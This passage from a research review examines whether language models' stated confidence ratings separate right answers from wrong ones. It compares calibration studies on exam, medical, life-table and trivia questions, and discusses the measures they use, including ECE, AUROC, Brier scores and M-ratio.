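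The larger gap is in how right answers are sorted. The classroom index divides them into knowledge and luck, but it counts a confident answer from memory as knowledge. This is a serious weakness for a language model, because its training text may include the test. That may have happened when ChatGPT took one of the physics concept tests that teachers use with such ratings. *HACK* sorts only wrong answers, so it doesn't separate cases where the model would still be right if someone changed the question from cases where it was only repeating a familiar string of words.

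The same method could partly divide that group. A researcher could take the questions that a model answers correctly six times out of six, record its certainty, and then change the opening words to see which answers turn wrong. If the answers that later fail had lower certainty from the start, that would be some evidence that low certainty can identify fragile correct answers. The published comparison instead measures certainty after the change, when some answers are already wrong, and finds that the wrong ones are less certain on the whole. This again links certainty to correctness, not to how the model reached the answer. Changing the opening words is also a mild test. A model that answers "polar bear" under every opening has shown that it can recall the fact, but it would take a different question about Greenland to find out whether it can use it.

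## How closely stated confidence follows correctness

If a model's stated confidence can expose pattern-matching, it will mostly do so by dropping when matching leads to a wrong answer. On exam questions, the confidence of 2024 models was hardly lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Several newer models distinguish the two fairly well, but they still give high ratings to many of their mistakes, and sometimes to answers about things that don't exist.

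### The first studies of self-rated answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. By this measure, the larger models they tested were fairly well calibrated on a range of tasks. These models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also listed other answers they had generated for the same question.

In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. They tested models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, which companies had trained further on people's preferences between replies. On three sets of factual questions, the stated ratings were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the ECE. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2024), however, Xiong, Hu and colleagues found that stated ratings ran too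 high, though less so in more capable models. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* cites the same work as finding that token probabilities followed accuracy better than stated ratings did, and suggests that models may have learned from human feedback to sound confident.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score, since ratings with a low ECE may still be useless for finding the mistakes.

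On medical questions, some models' stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In mid-2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam for *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. GPT-3.5 gave confidence ratings above 98 to 95% of its correct answers and 91% of its wrong ones. Across the nine models, AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and from 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. Token probability also had better Brier scores, so Tian's result does not hold for every kind of question. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models from the same period and found that their average confidence was 76.1% on correct answers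 and 74.4% on wrong ones.

Since then, companies have released reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering, and the best models' ratings now cover much more of the scale. Many companies also withhold token probabilities from outsiders, so the stated rating is the easiest measure of confidence to apply to every model. Two studies from 2026 test these ratings in detail.

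### Ratings on questions written for the purpose

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues published *Confidence Bench*, which gives results for 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote the questions by hand, 50 of each of four kinds.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | Where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over |
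| Precise calculation | The third decimal digit of √867 times √456, rounded |
| Word lookup | The fifth word of chapter seven of a Harry Potter novel |
| Unknowable | The colour of a kiosk on a certain corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026 |

The questions are new, so a model is unlikely to have stored their answers. It may still match them to a familiar type, because puzzles about marbles in upturned cups are common.

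Each question has four options. The prompt asks for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explains that 25 means a random guess. Every model answered the full set three times. The yardstick is a model that guesses at random and always reports 25. It is right a quarter of the time, so its expected Brier score is

0.25 × (0.25 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.1875

The table ranks the models by Brier score, where lower is better. The last column gives the score each model would have received if it had rated every answer at its overall accuracy, for example 76 each time for a model that is right 76% of the time.

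| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with a flat rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| *Human volunteer* | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
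| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models scored worse than the random guesser: Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat this as a sign of poor calibration, but even a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that baseline. A model that is right 70% of the time and rates its confidence in every answer at 70 has a Brier score of 0.21. The random guesser scores better because its failures are easier to predict.

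The flat rating is a fairer comparison, since a model can only beat it if its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash beat it slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it and Claude Sonnet 4 fell just short, so their ratings, taken at face value, were no better than giving every answer the same rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse. Nearly all its ratings were either near 25 or between 80 and 100, and they had little to do with whether its answers were right.

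The top two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, tie on the Brier score, but Claude improved on its flat rating by 43% and Gemini by only 28%. More of Gemini's score comes from being right more often. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, improved on their flat rating by half, more than any model did, but this is only one person's result.

Strong models rated their answers to the unknowable questions at about 25, as they should for a blind guess, yet they were right far more than a quarter of the time. Something in the questions or the options must have helped them. Perhaps one of the colours offered is more common for a kiosk in Madrid. If so, the models reached these correct answers by surface plausibility, and they did give them low ratings. But it is fairly obvious that nobody could know the answers to these questions, and a model can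 give a low rating for that reason without noticing anything about how it chose. Ordinary questions that a model answers by matching patterns lack this cue.

### Setting the difficulty in advance

A second study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), examines how confidence changes as questions get harder. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard tasks and often underconfident on easy ones, which they call the hard-easy effect. Testing for this effect in models requires a measure of each question's difficulty that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. To get one, the study used questions about death.

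Their test, LifeEval, gives a model a person's sex and the age that person has already reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and rates the chance that the guess falls within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables list the chance of dying at each age, so the researchers can calculate the true probability for any guess:

probability of success = Σ (chance of dying at each age within the allowed range)

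Suppose a model has to guess, to within one year, the age at which a man who has reached 25 will die, and it guesses 78. If 3.0% of such men die at 77, 3.1% at 78 and 3.2% at 79, the guess has a 9.3% chance of being right. Allowing 20 years on either side adds the chances for another 38 ages, which makes the same guess fairly safe. Adjusting the range changes the difficulty smoothly while the task stays the same. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 1 minus the success rate of the best possible guess.

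The preregistered study tested 11 models. On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average and had a 9.6% chance of being right. On the easiest, with a range of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and had a 92.0% chance. They lowered their ratings as the task got harder, but by much less than their chance of being right fell.

Models differ very widely, which the averages don't show. A slope summarises how much a model's overconfidence grows as questions get harder. The slope would be 0 if a model's confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, and about 1 if the model gave every question the same rating, because each point of lost accuracy would then add a point of overconfidence.

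| Model | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 1.00 |

The first column barely changes because all these models come close to 56.8%, the success rate of the best possible guesses. They are therefore about equally good at the task itself. They differ in whether they can tell an easy version from a hard one, and Claude Haiku 3's ratings suggest that it could not. Ratings correlated with the true probability at 0.94 on average for the five models that the study classes as reasoning models, compared with 0.48 for the other six. The division is not clean, since Gemini 2.5 Flash counts as a chat model and has a slope of only 0.19.

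Life tables are public, so models may have memorised them. Michael and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind every answer and look for specific values from the tables. It found strong evidence of recall in 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72% of those from DeepSeek-R1, the two models with the flattest slopes. The best ratings on LifeEval therefore often came with recalled figures, which fits the earlier point that a model should be well calibrated about reliable information it has memorised. Recall was not necessary for good calibration, however, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of only 0.04 and showed strong evidence of recall in just one answer. The hard-easy effect also remained when the researchers kept only the answers without signs of memorised values.

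The width of the range in a LifeEval question shows the model how hard the question is, but most questions give no such hint. The study therefore also used five ordinary sets of questions, and across all of them the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B was right 38% of the time and reported 90% confidence, while GPT-o3 was right on 97% of the same puzzles and reported 82%. Difficulty therefore has to be judged relative to each model. The puzzle figures cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers dropped any question to which even one model gave an unreadable answer.

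The usual explanation for the effect in people is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it varies less than accuracy does. Michael and colleagues think the same applies to models. Ratings are most inflated on unfamiliar and difficult questions, where pattern-matching probably fails most often, which makes them less useful for exposing it.

### Medical specialties

Many of these studies are in medicine because a doctor might act on a confident answer. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026), from the Charité hospital in Berlin, tested six models on 2,000 exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and gave its answer, then a second prompt showed it that answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

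| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The top two models are too close in expected calibration error (ECE) to rank.

Calibration varied more across specialties than across models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that skin questions have clearer answers and appear more often in training text, but they did not control for difficulty. Social and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy, so its higher ECE may be another instance of the hard-easy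 effect.

The low end of that range is also hard to interpret. With 100 questions and a true accuracy of 90%, chance typically moves the observed accuracy by about three points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE above zero. An average of 0.041 may be close to the lowest measurable with so few questions per specialty.

An ECE of 0.10 can come from underconfidence, so it doesn't imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, as Boie and colleagues say it does. A model that is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0.10 whether it rates every answer 100 or 80. At 100, one answer in ten is a confident mistake, but at 80 the ratings are too low.

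### Questions about an organ that does not exist

The tests so far don't show how a model reached its answer. Asking a question that no real knowledge can answer rules out one explanation, that the model knew the relevant facts. Griot (2025) argued that medical exams may overstate clinical understanding because they reward pattern recognition and test-taking tricks. Griot therefore had language models write textbooks and exam questions about the Glianorex, an imaginary organ about which no model could have learned real facts.

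Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues included some of these questions in MetaMedQA, a larger test presented in *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (2025). The test has 1,373 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, each with four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". The last option is correct for 162 questions. Of these, 100 concern the imaginary organ, and some of the rest are malformed, for instance because they refer to a missing picture.

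Ordinary overconfidence gives little evidence of whether an answer came from understanding or pattern-matching. A doctor who understands kidneys can be 95% sure of a wrong answer about them, and a model that understands the subject can likewise give a wrong answer a 95% rating. On a Glianorex question, a model that applies its medical knowledge should detect that it has none about this organ. If it picks an ordinary option anyway, the choice must come from something else, such as the phrasing of the options or a likeness to questions about real glands. A high rating then means that such cues were enough to produce confidence as well as an answer.

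Suppose a model that checks its knowledge gives a confident medical answer to 5% of Glianorex questions because it misreads them, while a model that matches patterns gives one to 50%. The pattern-matching model is then ten times as likely to give a confident answer, whereas in the earlier made-up example a high rating was slight evidence that the model was applying knowledge.

Models tend to answer these questions. Under the original prompt, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the 162 unanswerable questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, reran the test in September 2026 with GPT-6 Sol, which chose it for 8.6%. They do not report its confidence ratings on the unanswerable questions separately, but their other figures let us calculate the minimum number of wrong answers to these questions that it rated at 0.9 or higher. GPT-6 Sol got about 148 of the 162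 wrong. It made 237 errors on the whole test and rated 180 of them at 0.9 or higher, which leaves 57 with lower ratings. Even if all 57 were on unanswerable questions, at least 91 of the 148 wrong answers were rated at 0.9 or higher. At least 29 of those 91 must have been about the Glianorex, because only 62 of the unanswerable questions are about anything else.

Some of these confident errors may be reasonable. "None of the above" counts as wrong on a Glianorex question, but someone who realises the organ is imaginary could have good reason to choose it. Jev, the other model in the study, chose it for 38 of the 100 Glianorex questions, an ordinary option for 52 and "I don't know" for 10. There is no such breakdown for GPT-6 Sol.

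Another possible explanation is that models answer as if in an exam, where one picks the best option available. A model's rating may then be its estimate of the chance of being right if the question is a fair one. When Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no answer, it chose "I don't know" for 44% to 52% of the unanswerable ones, so it could often recognise them but did not do so unprompted. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*, a reanalysis from May 2026, also supports this explanation. It reports that GPT-5.5 recognised 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, far more than GPT-6 Sol did. But the reanalysis used an output format that also required a judgement on whether more information was needed, which is a hint. With that format, even the small and much weaker GPT-4.1-nano reached 25.9%.

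Recognising unanswerable questions is a separate skill from giving good ratings in general. Across all of MetaMedQA, GPT-5.5's ratings had an AUROC of 0.82 and GPT-6 Sol's had 0.80, both well above GPT-4o's 0.70 on similar exam questions in 2024. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.88 on a set of controlled diagnostic choices, and uses this result to dispute the claim that models lack metacognition, the ability to judge their own knowledge. The difference between the two skills is clearer in Jev, which writes no text and only assigns probabilities to the options it receives. Its developer trained it to make those probabilities match how often it is right. Its ECE on MetaMedQA was 0.063, less than half of GPT-6 Sol's 0.146, but it chose "I don't know" for only 10.5% of the unanswerable questions.

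### Declining to answer

Outside multiple-choice tests, a model can simply say that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a set of factual questions with open answers. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

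*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% in October. If two models with these rates each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the first would give wrong answers to 236 of the other 400. The second would give wrong answers to 16 and mostly decline the rest.

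The hallucination rate measures willingness to abstain, and the models aren't asked for confidence ratings. A model that attempted every question and rated all its wrong answers at 10 would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though its ratings would have flagged every mistake. Two models could also be equally confident in an answer, say 40%, and differ only in how confident they have to be before they give it. Training can move that threshold without changing what a model knows. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, 8%, but that doesn't show how many questions it can answer.

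The rate can change a lot from one model to the next. In September 2026, on an earlier version of the questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm later removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the rate is rising again.

Abstention also affects any later test of how models reach their answers. If a model declines the questions on which pattern-matching would have failed, its remaining answers will stay correct more often when someone rewords the questions, even if the model reaches them the same way as before. A comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon would therefore have to use questions that both models answered.

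## Whether a rating responds to the question and the answer

Suppose a model rates every answer at 95%. On an easy test of 1,000 questions it gets 950 right, so its ECE is 0 and its Brier score is 0.05, both excellent. On a harder test of the same length it gets 600 right, and its ECE rises to 0.35 and its Brier score to 0.36, although its ratings are the same. AUROC is 0.5 on both tests, because identical ratings can't distinguish the 50 mistakes on the easy test or the 400 on the harder one from the correct answers.

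*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a more useful model, which is right only 80% of the time but reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16, worse than the constant model's on the easy test, but its ratings separate all the wrong answers from the right ones, which constant ratings can't do.

A constant rating can't separate understanding from pattern-matching, because it is the same in both cases. It helps to check whether ratings vary, and what they vary with, before using them to infer how a model reached its answers.

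### Ratings near the top of the scale

Some small models come close to giving every answer the same rating. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and asked for a confidence percentage with each answer. On average, the models reported confidence of 95% or higher for 91.7% of their answers, with individual models ranging from 72.4% to 96.8%.

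AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, so the lower ratings fell on mistakes more often than chance would predict, but they were too rare to cover most of the mistakes. If a model makes 400 mistakes in 1,000 answers and gives 30 answers a rating below its usual one, AUROC is only 0.54 even if all 30 are mistakes.

Cacioli also replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right. The new instruction was to classify their confidence, and it no longer mentioned trivia questions, so the models may have stopped answering the questions.

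A model that gives nearly the same rating to every answer may still have information about its mistakes. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) retrained Gemma 3 4B, which had rated 97.7% of its answers near the top of the scale while getting 57.2% of them right. The model answered 2,000 training questions ten times each, and Cacioli set a target rating for each question based on the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The planned experiment used only questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high, and the ratings got slightly worse.

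In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli put the other questions back. The model learned to write either 5% or 95%, each about half the time. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it wrote 5% and 77% of the time when it wrote 95%. AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77, although accuracy fell to 49.7%. These targets reward answers the model can repeat, so a memorised answer that comes out right ten times in ten gets the same 95% as one the model worked out.

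### Checks from clinical questionnaires

Psychologists have long had to deal with people who fill in questionnaires by habit. If someone ticks "true" for every statement, their clinical scores reflect only that habit. Questionnaires such as the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory therefore contain validity scales to detect such habits. Psychologists check these scales first and do not interpret the other scores if they find such a habit.

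*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, April 2026) adapts these scales to language models. Twenty models answered 524 questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Six indices, most named after clinical scales, summarise these choices.

| Index | What it measures | Habit it detects |
|---|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps | Standing by everything |
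| K | Share of wrong answers that it bets on | Standing by everything |
| Fp | Share of right answers that it withdraws | Withdrawing too much |
| F | Share of answers it withdraws on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs | Withdrawing too much |
| RBS | Share of right answers withdrawn minus share of wrong answers withdrawn | Withdrawing the wrong ones |
| TRIN | Share of the model's more common choice | Making the same choice every time |

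If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and keeps 76 of the right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, L is 12/20, or 0.60, and Fp is 4/80, or 0.05. RBS is 0.05 − 0.40 = −0.35, which is negative because the model withdraws wrong answers more readily than right ones. A model that keeps all 100 answers has an L of 1 and an RBS of 0.

The April study classed a model as invalid if L reached 0.95, if F or Fp reached 0.50, or if RBS was above zero. TRIN alone could not make a model invalid, because a model that is nearly always right should nearly always keep its answer. Four models were invalid, including DeepSeek-R1, which seemed to keep its wrong answers and withdraw its right ones.

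### How the verdicts changed

DeepSeek-R1's strange pattern came from the software, which recorded refusals as wrong answers that the model had kept and bet on. The model had declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the free-text part of the test. In November, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) withdrew the April results and reanalysed the 452 questions that had two options and a fixed answer key.

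| Verdict | Models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | DeepSeek-R1 | Withdrew 95% of its right answers |
| Indeterminate | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | Kept 96% of their wrong answers, but gave too few wrong answers to be sure |
| Indeterminate | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano | No clear link between keeping an answer and being right |
| Valid | The other 15 | Kept right answers more often than wrong ones |

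A valid verdict now requires evidence that the model's choices vary with the correctness of its answers. The April rules did not require this, and a simulated model that kept 80% of its answers at random passed under them.

Accurate models are the hardest to judge, because the check depends on wrong answers and they give few. Even a model that keeps every wrong answer has to make at least 35 mistakes before the check can rule out chance, and half of the 20 models made fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 23 of its wrong answers but made only 24 mistakes. When Cacioli repeated the check on random halves of the questions, only 6 models got their original verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also finalized the new rules using the same data, so they still need to be tested on new answers.

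To apply the check to ratings from 0 to 100, the researcher must choose which ratings count as high, and the result depends heavily on this choice. Cacioli used ratings from 33 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. With a cut-off of 50, 24 of the models were invalid, while 28 were valid with a cut-off of 90. The models rarely give ratings below 50 even when they are wrong, so a program that withheld answers rated below 50 would withhold almost no answers.

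A model's result can also depend on how it is asked for its confidence. Gemma 3 1B passed the check when it chose between keeping and withdrawing its answers, but on MMLU it rated 96% of its answers at exactly 100, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 failed the keep-or-withdraw check, but its MMLU ratings had an AUROC of 0.77. Among the 20 models in both tests, those whose keep-or-withdraw choices followed correctness more closely did not tend to give ratings that followed it more closely (rank correlation of −0.07).

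Other data-processing errors have looked like model behavior. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) initially reported an AUROC of 0.53 for GPT-oss-120B on MMLU. The software had failed to find a rating in 980 of the model's 1,500 replies and had recorded each missing rating as 50. Without those replies, the AUROC is 0.80.

Grading errors can cause the same problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a grading program that treated "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as different answers. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for a Sonnet model. When the program marks a correct answer wrong, a high confidence rating for that answer looks like overconfidence.

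### Informative confidence and introspection

The indices only test whether a model's choices carry information about which answers are right. They would flag a random number generator that produced "keep" 95% of the time. A sceptic could object that checks designed for people's reports about themselves don't apply to a model, because it chooses "keep" by following a rule it learned in training, without looking inward. Cacioli accepts that the choices follow learned rules. He calls the method "a screen for informative confidence" and doesn't claim that a model that passes is examining its own knowledge.

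This limit is right because a rating can be informative without depending on the answer. It may depend only on how hard the question is, as in the earlier example of one easy and one hard question.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated ratings that depend only on the question. They gave each of 100,000 imaginary questions a difficulty, drew ten right or wrong answers to each, and rated every answer by its question's difficulty. The ratings had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though right and wrong answers to the same question got the same rating.

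### Changing the wording and changing the answer

Xia and colleagues tested ten methods of measuring confidence on 11 models, using four sets of factual questions, to find out what confidence responds to. To measure robustness, they reworded only the instruction, in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". For the other two measures, they kept the prompt fixed and sampled ten answers, which GPT-4o grouped by meaning.

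robustness = 1 − average spread of confidence over reworded instructions that lead to the same answer

stability = 1 − average spread of confidence over answers with the same meaning

sensitivity = average size of (difference in confidence between the most and least common answers − difference within the most common answer)

The spread is the standard deviation. Suppose a model names the capital of Australia ten times, and a method gives 0.9 to each of eight answers that mean Canberra and 0.6 to each of two that mean Sydney. Stability is then 1 and sensitivity is 0.3. If the method also gives the two Sydney answers 0.9, stability is still 1 but sensitivity is 0.

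These are the averages for five of the methods on PopQA, one of the four question sets. The two classifiers are small programs that the researchers trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
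| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Classifier reading the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Classifier reading only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Ratings from all five methods mostly stayed the same when only the wording changed, as they should. But stated confidence also hardly changed when the meaning of the answer changed, and its sensitivity was even lower on a set of science questions, at 0.03. The high robustness and stability of stated confidence are less impressive than they look, since a model that writes 95% every time would score 1 on both.

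The last row repeats the simulated case with real models. Its classifier sees only the question, so it can't respond to the answer, yet it has the lowest ECE in the table and a higher AUROC than stated confidence. Xia and colleagues think methods are more sensitive the closer they are to the text of the answer, which would explain why token probability and P(True) do better.

Sensitivity ignores direction, so a method scores just as well if it gives the higher rating to the wrong answer. A simulated method that assigned 0 or 1 at random, with the odds set by difficulty, had a sensitivity of 0.18. Its stability of 0.72 showed that the ratings were random, so the two measures have to be read together.

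Stability is desirable in a measure of correctness, but it makes it harder to detect how the model reached an answer. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" twice, once from knowledge it could apply elsewhere and once by completing a familiar string of words. The answers have the same meaning and are equally correct, so a perfectly stable method must rate them the same. It could separate understanding from pattern-matching only by comparing different questions, and differences in difficulty can easily confound that comparison.

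### Knowing and knowing that one knows

Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1950s, offers a way to separate how much someone knows from how well they can tell what they know. Imagine a radar operator who has to decide whether a flicker on the screen is an aircraft. An operator who reports every flicker will miss nothing but raise many false alarms. The theory separates the operator's ability to tell aircraft from noise, called d′ ("d prime"), from their readiness to say "aircraft":

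d′ = z(share of aircraft reported) − z(share of noise reported as aircraft)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. An operator who reports 84% of aircraft and mistakes 16% of noise for aircraft has a d′ of 2. A second operator, with shares of 93% and 31%, also has a d′ of about 2. The two are equally good at telling aircraft from noise and differ only in how much evidence they need before reporting an aircraft.

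The operator can also rate how sure they are of each decision. A second measure, meta-d′, is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the operator's relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives an efficiency ratio, the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, and the ratings have lost some of the information that went into the decisions. This method treats success at the task as knowledge, so a memorised answer counts fully.

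The first version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* applied the M-ratio to trivia questions, which Cacioli later recognised as a mistake. A model answering an open-ended question doesn't choose between two options, as an operator does between aircraft and noise, so nothing corresponds to d′. Cacioli had used "right" and "wrong" in place of "aircraft" and "noise", so both d′ and meta-d′ came from the same table of confidence against correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ then gives a ratio near 1 for any model. The remaining differences came from the shape of the confidence distributions, not from how well the models judged their answers.

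The corrected paper measures how much the confidence rating reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right:

efficiency = (uncertainty before seeing the rating − average uncertainty after) / uncertainty before

Uncertainty about whether an answer is right is measured in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a coin flip. In the ten answers used earlier to illustrate ECE, five of the six rated 0.9 were right, as were two of the four rated 0.6. The uncertainty is 0.88 bits before seeing the ratings. Afterwards, it is 0.65 bits for the answers rated 0.9 and 1 bit for those rated 0.6, a weighted average of 0.79. The ratings therefore reduce uncertainty by 0.09 bits, or about 10%, whereas giving every answer the same rating would not reduce it.

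Cacioli applied this measure to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using their token probabilities rather than stated ratings. The least accurate model initially appeared to have the most informative confidence, and the most accurate model the least. This result did not hold up either, because the grading program often rejected right answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's right answers but only 26% of another's.

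With better grading, efficiency on TriviaQA ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. The rank correlation between efficiency and accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. Some grading errors remain, so the corrected order of the models is still provisional.

The simpler AUROC ranked the four models in the same order as the new measure. It has also been steadier than the M-ratio. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran one model on the same 3,000 trivia questions with its parameters stored at two levels of numerical precision. Arts went from the worst of four subjects by M-ratio (0.61) to the best (1.54), while the order by AUROC didn't change. Cacioli attributed the change in M-ratio to the effect of precision on its denominator, d′, but the questions were open-ended, so the ratio was unsound at either precision.

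When a new model replaces an old one, AUROC still mixes changes in accuracy with changes in the model's ability to judge whether its answers are right. It can rise because the new model gives its mistakes lower ratings, or because it no longer makes the mistakes that the old model rated highly. In the *Atlas*, Cacioli separated these two causes by taking the MMLU questions that the older model had answered wrongly with a rating of at least 70.

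| Change of model | AUROC | Mistakes corrected | Change in rating on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 to 0.77 | 83% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.5 | 0.71 to 0.80 | 35% | −7.9 points |

Gemma mostly learned the answers. Opus corrected fewer of its mistakes, but it became less sure of those it still made.

### The choice of scale

Even a model with good information about its mistakes has to express it on the scale it is given. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers 100, and 79% of those answers were right.

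Dai and Wang then added a seventh model and compared scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20, 0–50 and 0–100. All seven models had their highest M-ratio on the 0–20 scale, with gains of 0.03 to 0.08 over 0–100. Raising the bottom of the scale made the results worse. On a scale from 60 to 100, GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69, because the models' ratings clustered at the top of the range.

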